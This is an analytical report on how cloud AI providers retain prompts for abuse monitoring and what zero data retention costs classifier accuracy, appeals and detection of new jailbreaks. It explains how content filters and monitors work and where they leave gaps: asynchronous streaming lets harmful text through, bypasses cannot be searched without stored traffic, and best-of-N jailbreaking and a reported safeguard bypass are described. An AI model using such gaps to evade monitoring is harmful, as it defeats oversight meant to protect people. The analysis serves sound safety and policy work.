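Many businesses buy access to models through a cloud company, which usually sets the retention terms. On AWS's Bedrock, the customer chooses a retention mode for each geographic region or project, and each model has a list of allowed modes. AWS's *Data retention* describes these modes as of November 23, 2026. Under "none", AWS writes no prompts or answers to durable storage and shares nothing with the model's developer. Under "default", it follows the policy for that model. A mode called "aws_review" also lets AWS staff read the text, which some developers require before they allow access to a model.

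If a customer has chosen "none" and one of its programs calls a model that requires retention, AWS blocks the request. This protects the customer better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's ZDR, under which a programmer can unknowingly use a feature that stores content. Under a more permissive mode, AWS still stores no more than the model requires. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 accepts "none", so AWS keeps nothing from it under any setting.

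For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, and runs further automated checks on it. Eligible customers can ask for full zero data retention. When AWS detects a possible violation, it can email customers to ask how they are using Bedrock, and may suspend their access if they don't respond. AWS can do this without stored text, but would have little to check their answers against.

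Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets out separate rules for three groups of models as of November 23, 2026. For ordinary Gemini models, Google may log prompts when its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. It can keep these prompts for up to 90 days, and authorized employees may read them. This applies only to customers who accepted Google's standard online terms. Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt by default.

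The second group, "Google Frontier Models", so far contains only a version of Gemini 4 Argon labeled "Cyber Permissive". Google may log every prompt and response to this model for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. Software analyzes usage patterns and breaks the text into anonymized "shingles", short overlapping pieces that make similar texts easier to find. Google says these logs meet ZDR standards for customers with Master Agreements because the logs stay in the customer's environment and Google has no right to have a person review them.

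The third group, "Advanced AI", consists of other companies' models, including all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google keeps logs of all traffic to these models for up to 30 days, and a project can opt out only if the model's developer offers ZDR and approves the request. In May 2026, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* allowed storage for up to 60 days, outside the customer's account. By August, Google Cloud had promised to give 30 days' notice before adding any generally available feature to the group.

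Google Cloud customers who want zero retention also have to change several settings themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* (as of October 30, 2026). On some models, Google stores cached data at rest for up to 24 hours unless the customer disables this. The Interactions API saves conversations unless the developer opts out. If a developer connects a model to Google Search, Google stores the resulting queries for up to three days. If the developer connects it to Google Maps, Google stores prompts and answers for 30 days. Customers can avoid storage by these two features only by not using them.

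### The 2025 preservation order

All these contracts make some exception for legal demands, but a recent lawsuit suggests that ZDR can limit what those demands reach. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had to keep conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted, as well as ordinary API traffic that would have expired after 30 days. It told customers that the order did not affect ZDR traffic, because it had never stored that data. The duty to preserve new data ended in September 2025.

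This is strong evidence for the privacy argument, since customers who relied on a promise of later deletion lost that protection for months, while those on ZDR kept theirs. But it is only one case, and because it involved an order to preserve records, it doesn't settle whether a court could make a provider start recording traffic it had never stored. The same kind of order could also have covered text kept under a carve-out.

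### Anthropic's retention rule for Fable and Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards and is on general sale, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. Anthropic designated both as Covered Models, which by default require at least 30 days of retention on every platform that offers them. This changed little for business customers on ordinary terms, whose data Anthropic already kept, but it affected customers who had negotiated ZDR.

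Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, as of July 26, 2026, gives the main reason for keeping data, which is that some attacks become visible only across several requests. Examples include espionage campaigns, extortion campaigns, and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt in the hope that one gets through. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* said the company had also seen misuse involving credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), Anthropic also wanted the data to help reduce false positives.

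These reasons support keeping some text for some time, but they don't explain why the period should be 30 days, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out. Anthropic has argued only for "a meaningful period of time". The simplest explanation may be that it already deleted ordinary API data within 30 days.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text. When the company's systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each review.

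A customer that uses Anthropic's own API can turn on retention for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others. ZDR is then unavailable for everything in the workspace with retention, so it makes sense to keep work with older models in a different one. On Bedrock, this separation is unnecessary because retention depends on the model.

### The objections

Forrester's main complaint was that the rule overrode agreements customers had already negotiated. A company with a zero-retention contract lost that protection for any traffic it sent to these models and could not opt out. Forrester also warned that a company's software vendors could adopt Fable 5 overnight, which might put the company's data under the new rule even if the company never chose the model.

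Forrester also noted that the 30-day window matched a period in a White House executive order on AI, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility had become more closely linked. This argument is weak because, by Forrester's own description, the order set up a voluntary framework for companies to share their models with the government before release, which has little to do with customers' prompts.

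Microsoft was the best-known company to limit use of Fable 5. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that Microsoft had restricted employees' use of the model while its lawyers reviewed the data retention policy. According to Free Press Journal, the restriction applied to the model list in Microsoft's internal versions of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, and employees could still use other Claude models because those remained under ZDR. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* attributes the story to Reuters, which cited The Verge, so the coverage may well rest on a single report.

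By Anthropic's account, many regulated companies understood the security argument but still found the models difficult to use. If Anthropic stored their data, the companies would have to tell all their customers about a new data vendor, amend contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Many must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers lack the clearance that the companies' own staff have for this work.

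The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers personal data, and it allows companies to store such data if they have a legal basis and keep it no longer than necessary. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, writes that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, which is too sweeping. The problems with contracts and confidentiality better explain why these companies stayed away.

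### A partial reversal

Anthropic changed its position at the start of September 2026. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. It also offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. The title of Willing's article overstates the change, since the temporary offer excluded Mythos and the 30-day rule remained the default for everyone else.

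On November 9, Anthropic designated Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as Covered Models, bringing the total to six. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as of November 24, extends the temporary offer to Fable 5.2. Eligible customers may use ZDR with the three Fable models for their own internal business applications, and providers of certain products built on Claude may offer the option to their business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer, for example in response to misuse. Its real-time classifiers still check all traffic. On Bedrock, the offer runs only until December 31, 2026.

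Metz reports that the early version of EFS, which Anthropic began rolling out in late November, still requires customers to keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic therefore still holds that these models need stored text, but customers now hold that text. Its less capable models remain available under Legacy ZDR, and Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that the company decided not to apply the retention rule to the latest version of Opus.

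OpenAI, by contrast, still offers ZDR to eligible customers for its most advanced models and reserves the right to withdraw it from individual customers. Most customers are unaffected, but OpenAI needs grounds to act against a particular customer before it withdraws ZDR. Anthropic's rule covers everyone who uses the model, including attackers whom nobody suspects yet.

### Who holds the cloud customers' text?

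In June, customers who wanted to use Fable 5 on Bedrock had to agree to share their data with Anthropic. AWS announced at launch that customers had to opt into a mode that let Bedrock keep their prompts and answers and pass them to the model's developer. It also said that Anthropic required 30-day retention and human review. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* listed this as the only mode available for Fable 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS.

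That has since changed. By July 26, Anthropic was telling customers that data retained on Bedrock stays in AWS. By November, AWS had introduced "aws_review", a mode in which its own staff do the reviewing, and had labeled the sharing mode "legacy". Customers still using the old mode share nothing with Anthropic. However, AWS says only that it does not share content with developers "today", so it is unclear whether any text reached Anthropic in the first weeks after launch. AWS's pages also differ on which requests it may review. The abuse-detection page mentions only flagged traffic, while the later data-retention page allows AWS to review any request to these models.

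It is less clear whether Anthropic receives data retained on Google Cloud. According to Anthropic's December documentation, the data stays within Google's environment, but Google's November page still lists sharing with Anthropic as a condition of using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That sentence does not mention the newer versions, so it could be left over from June. Until the companies resolve the conflict, a cautious customer should assume that Anthropic may receive the data.

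Product names can also be misleading. AWS customers can buy Claude through Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS under its own retention policy and handles the retained data itself.

### The terms compared

Neither AWS nor Google states in the terms described above whether it keeps classifier scores, so the table marks both as open, as it does for OpenAI.

| Arrangement and date of terms (2026) | Content kept | Scores kept | Who may read it | Main exceptions | Who qualifies |
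|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ZDR (Nov 6) | None in the abuse log; encrypted cache for up to 24 hours | Open | OpenAI reviewers, for flagged images | Possible CSAM images; Safety Retention; features that store data | Customers that OpenAI approves |
| OpenAI, modified abuse monitoring (Nov 6) | None in the abuse log; saved responses for 30 days by default | Open | OpenAI reviewers, for flagged images | Possible CSAM images; Safety Retention | Customers that OpenAI approves |
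| Anthropic, Legacy ZDR (Dec 4) | None unless flagged, then up to 2 years | Yes; up to 7 years after a flag under the ordinary business terms | Anthropic, for flagged text | Flagged text; legal duties; Covered Models; features that store data | Organizations that Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, Covered Models by default (Nov 24) | All text, for at least 30 days | Yes; up to 7 years after a flag under the ordinary business terms | Approved Anthropic reviewers, after a flag | Temporary ZDR on Fable models; customer-held storage under EFS | Any business customer for Fable; approved partners for Mythos |
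| Amazon Bedrock, "none" mode (Nov 23) | None | Open | AWS, for flagged images | Possible CSAM images | Any customer, for models that accept this mode |
| Amazon Bedrock, Fable models (Nov 23) | All text, for up to 30 days | Open | AWS | ZDR until December 31 for customers eligible for EFS | Customers that allow AWS review |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Gemini models (Nov 23) | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days; cache for up to 24 hours | Open | Authorized Google employees | Google Search and Maps features store more | Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from prompt logging by default |
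| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" (Nov 23) | All text, for up to 30 days | Open | Authorized Google employees; possibly Anthropic, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | ZDR where the model's developer approves it | Customers that accept the addendum |

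## What does Azure OpenAI's opt-out from human review change?

Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI, a service on its Azure cloud. Microsoft runs the models on its own machines and tells customers that it does not make their prompts or answers available to OpenAI, so it has to monitor for misuse itself. Its opt-out is called modified abuse monitoring, the same name as OpenAI's setting. Once Microsoft approves a customer for the opt-out, it stops storing the customer's text for abuse monitoring, and its employees stop reviewing that text. Automated checks can continue, and Microsoft can still suspend the customer.

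In October 2025, Microsoft extended these terms to all the models it sells as "Azure Direct Models" in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The terms do not cover Claude because, according to Microsoft, Anthropic processes the data for that model.

### The default process

Azure's content filter, which Microsoft now calls "guardrails", checks the prompt and the answer while the request is running. It rates text as safe, low, medium or high severity in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft in December 2025, it blocks anything rated medium or high by default. Additional classifiers check for attempts to manipulate the model and for copyrighted text. They are on by default, but any customer can turn them off.

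Abuse monitoring is a separate system that looks for repeated misuse. It begins with classifiers that detect harmful text and images and rate their severity. Other software then looks for patterns in those ratings, including how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behavior seems intentional. Microsoft says repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, are likely to produce a high score.

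The system scores each Azure resource (one instance of the service a customer has set up), not each person using the customer's app, according to *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024).

When the classifiers flag a request or the software finds a suspicious pattern, Microsoft may take a sample of the text for review. A language model usually reviews it first. If the model's confidence is too low in a complex case, or if automated review is unavailable, a Microsoft employee may read the text and confirm or correct the result. The employee looks up individual requests by ID from a secured workstation, and a manager must approve access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

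If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, except when the abuse is severe or recurring. Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access if the problem continues.

### How much text does Microsoft normally store?

In 2023, Microsoft stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, as Redmond Channel Partner reported in *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy*. By February 2025, Microsoft had removed the statement about 30-day storage from its privacy documentation. Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, asked on the company's support forum whether the policy had changed, and a Microsoft employee moderating the forum replied that the 30-day limit still applied. Another moderator gave the same figure in January 2026. Forum replies are weaker evidence than contract terms,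 but the newer documentation does not contradict these replies.

It is less clear whether Microsoft still stores everything. As of May 2026, its documentation describes a store of prompts and answers for human review but does not specify how much traffic goes into it. It also states that the language model's review does not require storage. But employees may read requests that are part of a suspicious pattern, as well as requests the system has flagged. That would be difficult if Microsoft stored only flagged text, so it probably stores more.

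The opt-out deprives reviewers of the harmless-looking requests that came before a flagged one only if Microsoft would otherwise have stored those requests.

### What stops and what continues

| Step | Default | Modified abuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Blocks medium and high severity | Unchanged |
| Classification for abuse | Runs on prompts and answers | Can continue |
| Detection of patterns | Uses frequency, severity and apparent intent | Can probably continue using scores, but not earlier text |
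| Automated review | Covers a sample of suspicious text | Can continue, but only as each request runs |
| Storage for human review | Up to 30 days | Stops |
| Human review | Covers some cases that software cannot settle | Stops |
| Notice by email | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension | Possible | Possible |

Even when a customer opts out of human review, Microsoft reserves the right to run automated review, including with language models, when the customer sends a prompt or the model generates an answer. If Microsoft finds signs of severe or recurring abuse this way, it may limit the customer's access. Recognizing recurring abuse requires some record of earlier requests, such as scores or counts, but Microsoft does not specify what it keeps or for how long.

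By default, employees see only a small part of the traffic, mostly the cases that the software found hardest to judge. Microsoft does not explain how it handles these cases when no person can read the text. It could ignore them, or it could contact the customer based on an uncertain score.

A customer that receives such an email may have to rely on its own records to answer it. In April 2026, Microsoft warned customers to be ready to respond to these emails to avoid a service interruption.

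Microsoft may also ask the customer to turn human review back on. OpenAI's Safety Retention clause lets OpenAI impose storage by written notice, whereas Microsoft asks for the customer's agreement. The difference may be small in practice, since the customer would be agreeing in order to reduce the risk of suspension. As with OpenAI's clause, turning review back on would not recover earlier requests.

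Customers can do some of the monitoring themselves. In March 2024, Microsoft released a preview of a tool that looks for abusive users within a customer's app. The customer attaches an anonymous user ID to each request. Small classifiers and language models then assess the text in transit, and the tool combines their results into a score for each user, as Qiyang explains. The customer gets a report on the users who seem abusive. This report could help the customer answer a notice from Microsoft, although a user score does little to show that the requests were harmless.

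### The content filter is a separate setting

Modified abuse monitoring does not turn off the content filter. Customers have to apply for modified content filters on a separate form. As of June 2026, Microsoft let any customer change the severity at which the filter blocks text, but required approval to turn the filter partly or fully off.

A customer can have either modification without the other. A hospital summarizing patient records might want Microsoft to store nothing but have no reason to turn off the filter. A company that moderates violent posts might not object to Microsoft storing them but need the filter off, because it would block the posts the company has to assess.

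A customer can also apply for both. If Microsoft approves, the model can return text that the filter would have blocked, and Microsoft has no copy to review later. The abuse classifiers could still score that text, since Microsoft describes them as part of a different system. They would be the main remaining check apart from the model's own refusals.

### Synchronous and asynchronous filtering

Customers can also choose when the filter checks an answer. In the default, synchronous mode, Azure holds back each chunk of the answer until the filter has checked it, so the user waits slightly longer. If the filter finds a violation, it blocks that chunk and returns an error.

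In asynchronous mode, Azure sends each token as soon as the model produces it, and the filter checks the text afterward. If the filter finds a violation, it sends a signal and stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees in *Content streaming* that the signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the violating text, so a user could receive a paragraph or two of harmful text before the stream stops.

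Microsoft illustrates this with a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The lyrics begin to appear, then the filter flags protected material somewhere between characters 65 and 1,056 and stops the response. The customer's software is supposed to remove the text the user has already seen. This works for a company that wants to protect its users, but someone who wants the harmful text can leave it on the screen or save it.

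When Microsoft announced asynchronous filtering, it limited the feature to customers approved for modified content filters. By April 2026, any customer could turn it on. Asynchronous filtering doesn't change what Microsoft stores. But if a customer uses it and has also opted out of storage, some harmful text can reach a user with no copy kept for Microsoft's employees to review later.

### Who can opt out

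Modified abuse monitoring is available only to customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program. A small company that signs up for Azure online may be unable to apply, even if its data is sensitive. In July 2025, Microsoft told applicants to expect a response within 5 to 10 business days, though some reviews take longer.

In 2024, customers had to register before using Azure OpenAI and attest to every purpose they would use it for, according to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft has since dropped registration for most models, but still requires an application to modify monitoring or turn off filters. Under the July 2025 rules, applicants had to select their intended use. In at least one version of the form, Microsoft also asked the organization to confirm that it had measures in place to ensure responsible use, and to acknowledge the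 risks of turning off abuse monitoring.

Approval applies to a whole Azure subscription, the unit Microsoft uses to group and bill a customer's services. The customer can't limit it to one resource, so a company that wants the opt-out for only one sensitive application needs a separate subscription for that application. Otherwise, Microsoft also stops storing text from the company's other applications in the same subscription, including any that are more open to misuse.

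Microsoft warns that it may apply stricter criteria to some advanced models but does not name them. Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which announces that model's release on Foundry, mentions content filtering and monitoring but not whether customers can use Astra with storage turned off. Preview features may be another exception. In August 2026, Microsoft reserved the right to store customers' text from AI previews and have employees review flagged data, unless a preview's own terms differ.

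### Checking that storage is off

An approved customer can check whether storage for abuse monitoring is off by opening the resource's overview page in the Azure portal and selecting "JSON view", or by requesting the same information from the command line. The list of capabilities includes "ContentLogging" with the value "false" if storage is off, and omits the entry if storage is on.

This is more than most providers' customers get, and it protects against mistakes such as running an application in a subscription that Microsoft never approved. But it shows only how Microsoft has configured the resource, so the customer still has to trust that Microsoft's systems follow the setting.

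Like other providers' zero-retention terms, the opt-out doesn't stop every feature from storing data. For example, Azure's Responses API still saves message history in the customer's own Azure resource, where the customer can delete it.

Advice on Microsoft's support forum about getting zero data retention has been confusing. In *How can I get a zero data retention agreement*, Lesson (2026) asked how a property appraisal platform could prevent any storage. One moderator answered that there was no self-service option and suggested contacting Microsoft for contractual assurances. Another correctly pointed to modified abuse monitoring and warned about the features that store data. An automated answer recommended negotiating a tailored agreement.

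### The low-risk condition

Microsoft used to present the opt-out as being for low-risk uses. Its documentation already included this condition by February 2023, when Kaz (2023), in *How to opt out the logging and human review process*, asked what counted as a "low-risk use case".

Some medical research requires opting out of human review. Jeong (2024), in *How can I opt out of human review for my data*, wanted to process hospital records with Azure OpenAI under a data-use agreement that required it. A Microsoft moderator replied that eligible customers with a low-risk use could apply to opt out. The records were highly sensitive, but researchers summarizing them are unlikely to be developing malware, so Microsoft had little reason to read their prompts.

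According to a November 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, the opt-out was for customers with sensitive, confidential or legally regulated data "where the likelihood of harmful outputs and/or misuse is low". These customers also had to attest to specific uses.

By March 2025, Microsoft was describing the opt-out more broadly, as covering customers with highly sensitive or confidential data and those that "don't want or don't have the right" to let Microsoft store and review their text. The description did not include a low likelihood of misuse or attestation to specific uses. The same wording was still there in April 2026.

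The change in wording doesn't establish that Microsoft now accepts high-risk customers. The passage describes why customers might want to apply, not how Microsoft decides whom to approve. The employee who answered Simon in February 2025 wrote that approval depended on the specific use, and in July 2025 Microsoft still limited services of this kind to certain uses. By June 2026, it referred only to "additional requirements" without listing them publicly, so it may still reject risky uses but no longer says publicly that it does.

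Microsoft has not explained the change. It may have had less need for human reviewers. In November 2024, it updated its documentation to describe a new AI review of prompts and answers, a kind of review that can work without stored text. The warning about stricter criteria for advanced models appeared between July 2025 and April 2026, so Microsoft may now focus more on what a model can do and less on what the customer plans to do with it.

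The condition limited the harm from losing human review. Microsoft's reviewers would rarely have found abuse in traffic from customers that are unlikely to misuse the models, so little is missed if only those customers are exempt. If Microsoft also exempts customers whose users might well attempt misuse, the same loss of accuracy lets more abuse through.

### How much accuracy is lost?

Microsoft acknowledges that without human review, detection "may be less accurate". It gives no figure for the loss anywhere in its abuse monitoring documentation. It also doesn't say whether it expects to miss more abuse, accuse more innocent customers, or both.

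Microsoft could estimate part of the loss using data from customers who haven't opted out. Its employees already confirm or correct automated decisions, so it could publish how often they correct them and in which direction. The estimate would be imperfect for customers who have opted out, because their traffic may be quite different. It would also leave out abuse that the software never flagged, since reviewers would not normally see those requests.

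## What happens when the classifier is wrong and nothing was stored?

Being able to review flags matters because most of them can be false, even when the classifier is rarely wrong. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags would be correct.

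The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* the false-positive rate. In the example *p* is only 1 in 100,000, so even a small *f* swamps it. For half the flags to be right, *f* would have to fall to about 0.001%. By comparison, the lowest refusal rate among the Anthropic systems described earlier was 0.036%, nearly 40 times as high.

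If the provider stores the flagged text, a slower model can reread all 10,095 flagged cases before the provider acts on them. Suppose that model clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the correct ones. About 186 cases would remain, nearly half of them real. At five minutes each, staff could read those in about 15 hours, compared with more than 800 hours for all 10,095.

Without stored text, the provider has to decide while the request is running. It can still use a second classifier, as the cascades do, but only for as long as the customer will wait. If it blocks everything the classifier flags, it interrupts 10,000 harmless requests a day to stop 95 harmful ones. If it raises the threshold, it might cut the false alarms to 1,000 but let 30 harmful requests through instead of five.

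A provider can also make each false alarm less disruptive. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag a request, a less capable model answers it. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately added a wide "safety margin", so the classifiers also block requests that have only a small chance of being harmful. Switching to a weaker model requires no stored text, but it doesn't help a biologist who needs the stronger one.

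Anthropic can also review its flags later, because its Legacy ZDR terms let it keep flagged text. OpenAI's ZDR and Microsoft's opt-out ordinarily don't allow this. None of the three keeps requests that the classifier let through.

### Settling an appeal

Suppose a provider suspends a hospital's account after a series of flags, and the hospital replies that its doctors were asking about overdoses in order to treat them. If the provider has the text, someone can read it and probably settle the matter the same day.

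OpenAI says it may reassess an enforcement decision based on additional information from the user. For a ZDR customer, that information may be the only text available. In August 2026, OpenAI said that customers of its new monitoring system could choose to share content from their own systems when appealing.

Using the customer's own logs to review a flag works if the customer keeps good ones. An honest customer without logs has little way to show that the flag was wrong, while a dishonest customer can submit edited text. The provider could run the submitted text through the same version of the classifier and compare the result with the original score, if it kept the score. Storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each flagged request would allow a stronger check, because only the exact original text would match it. But neither method would reveal unflagged requests that the customer left out.

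### Counting the misuse that got through

When misuse is rare, a provider can estimate its classifier's false-positive rate from the share of requests flagged, without reading any of them. In the example, the classifier flags 0.101% of all requests, and its true false-positive rate is 0.1%. The provider can't estimate the rate of misses this way, because a harmful request that scores below the threshold leaves the same record as a harmless one.

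Measuring misses is hard even with stored text. In the example, five harmful requests a day are mixed in with almost 10 million others, so reviewers would have to read about two million at random to expect to find one. Searching where misses are likely, such as among requests that scored just below the threshold, makes more sense. Reviewers can also read the history of an account that the provider banned on other evidence. If they find 40 harmful requests and the classifier flagged only 25, they can study the 15 it missed. But they can do this only if the provider stored the text before anyone suspected the account.

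Under zero retention, the provider can run a slower classifier on a random sample of live requests and store only the number of times the two classifiers disagree. A sudden rise could reveal that a new attack is spreading. However, nobody can read the disputed requests to find out which classifier was right, and the count will not include attacks that both classifiers miss.

OpenAI can require a customer to use Private Retention with PSP instead of ZDR. OpenAI may then keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review. If the sample includes unflagged requests, software could search it for content the classifier missed.

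The main substitute for stored records is to write harmful prompts and see how many get through. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports such a test on high-risk medical questions. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a general-purpose classifier that developers can call from their own software, blocked only 46% of the harmful questions, though it flagged almost no harmless ones. The researchers could find this weakness without any hospital's records. But the test measures only the share of the researchers' own prompts that get through. A provider can't use it to learn how many harmful requests its customers sent last month, or whether real attackers use methods the researchers didn't think of.

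### Retraining on new attacks

To update a classifier, a provider needs examples of the new attack and of harmless requests that resemble it. Anthropic's method of generating training data from written rules can supply both without customer text.

The best evidence that this works comes from biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, reports that an update reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for feedback, generated new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic was storing customer traffic by then, but the post does not attribute any of the improvement to that traffic.

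The classifier had started out extremely broad, so there were probably many easy corrections. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports another improvement, 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allowed people to use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Requests that the new policy permits no longer trigger a block, even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

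Anthropic also learns of new attacks from outside researchers. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Earlier that month, a company spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined its classifiers to respond to new threats.

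Real traffic would be particularly useful for correcting these errors, because the classifier has to learn not to flag customers' ordinary debugging. Stored traffic may also contain attacks that no researcher has found. Under zero retention, the provider learns about such an attack only if something flags it or someone reports it.

A provider that stores text may still have promised not to train on it. OpenAI says it does not use API data to train or improve its models unless the customer opts in. If that promise covers safety classifiers, OpenAI can't retrain them on most business customers' logs. Anthropic's narrower promise for Fable and Mythos rules out training new Claude models and any use unrelated to safety, which seems to allow training classifiers.

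### Searching old traffic after a new bypass

When a provider learns of a new bypass, it needs to find out whether anyone has already used it. If the provider still has the old text, it can run the updated classifier over that text and investigate the matches.

Anthropic was in a good position to search its stored traffic after the Amazon report. Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, with the 30-day retention rule already in force, and Anthropic suspended it on June 12 because of US export controls. When Anthropic announced the new classifier on June 30, it should therefore still have had all the business traffic from those few days. It didn't say in the announcement whether it had searched that traffic.

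Under zero retention, a provider that discovers a technique for bypassing its classifier can block it from then on but cannot search for earlier uses. Stored scores are little help, because a successful bypass produces low scores. Customers could search their own logs, but they would need the new classifier or a description of the technique, and a description would also be useful to attackers. A customer that had used the technique would have no reason to report it.

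Ordinary 30-day retention has limits too. If attackers have shared a technique privately for three months, the provider can search only the last month.

How much the missing records matter depends on what the bypass let someone do. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified in the Amazon report, so earlier uses of that technique probably did little damage. If a bypass had given someone detailed help with a biological weapon, finding that person would matter far more than updating the classifier.

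### Errors on hospital, legal and security work

A classifier learns which words and formats tend to accompany misuse in its training data. "Lethal dose" may be a useful warning sign in general chat traffic, but a toxicologist might use the phrase routinely. Hospitals, law firms and security companies have strong reasons to ask for zero retention, so the text a provider can use to tune the classifier may contain little of their work.

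In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how often stateless detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions, flag harmless prompts. Their most accurate trained detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts similar to its training data, but 31% of harmless prompts that touched on security, instructions or model behavior, drawn from public collections. A simple keyword matcher raised no false alarms on the ordinary test set but flagged 23% of a larger set of such prompts, so vocabulary alone explains part of the problem.

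They also tested two detectors on 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks in each of four professional fields. One detector relies on word frequencies, and the other is a small language model called DistilBERT.

| Field | Word-frequency detector: harmless texts flagged | Word-frequency detector: attacks caught | DistilBERT: harmless texts flagged | DistilBERT: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0% | 98.8% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
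| Legal | 25.2% | 96.8% | 25.4% | 99.2% |
| Finance | 1.2% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Code | 0.4% | 91.6% | 2.9% | 43.5% |

The same DistilBERT detector would raise almost no false alarms at a hospital, block a quarter of a law firm's harmless text, and miss more than half the attacks on a software company. The figure for legal text varied widely between training runs, so it is a rough estimate. Shire and Kim designed these tests to expose weaknesses, and the results don't predict error rates in a live service.

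*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) comes closer to the situation of a provider that has never seen a customer's traffic. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained probes on 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time and testing the probe on it. One dataset consisted of harmless emails from the energy company Enron. A probe trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of them, while a probe trained without any Enron emails wrongly flagged 17.4%, although the two tests used different samples.

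Fomin compared this method with ordinary testing on four language models, measuring how often a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. In ordinary testing, the figure was over 99% for every model. Leaving out whole datasets lowered it by 8 to 16.5 percentage points. A likely reason is that the probes partly learn to recognize where a text comes from, which works as a shortcut when, for example, every Enron email is harmless. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

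Other studies find large shifts. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), which describes a competition entry, reports that one safety classifier scored 0.834 in validation but 0.448 on test data from a different distribution. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), false-positive rates on one set of legal prompts were zero for Azure Content Safety, 15% for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail and 100% for Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta. The set seems to be small, and a classifier that flags nothing would also have a false-positive rate of zero.

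These studies mostly tested small or general-purpose classifiers, not the ones used with the most advanced models. They are good evidence that a provider can't assume its average error rate applies to a hospital or a law firm, but much weaker evidence of how large the difference is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

The provider can detect some of the shift from its flag counts. If the classifier flags 3% of a law firm's requests and 0.1% of everyone else's, something about the firm is unusual. Without the text of the requests, the provider can't tell whether the classifier is wrongly flagging contracts or one of the firm's employees is misusing the model.

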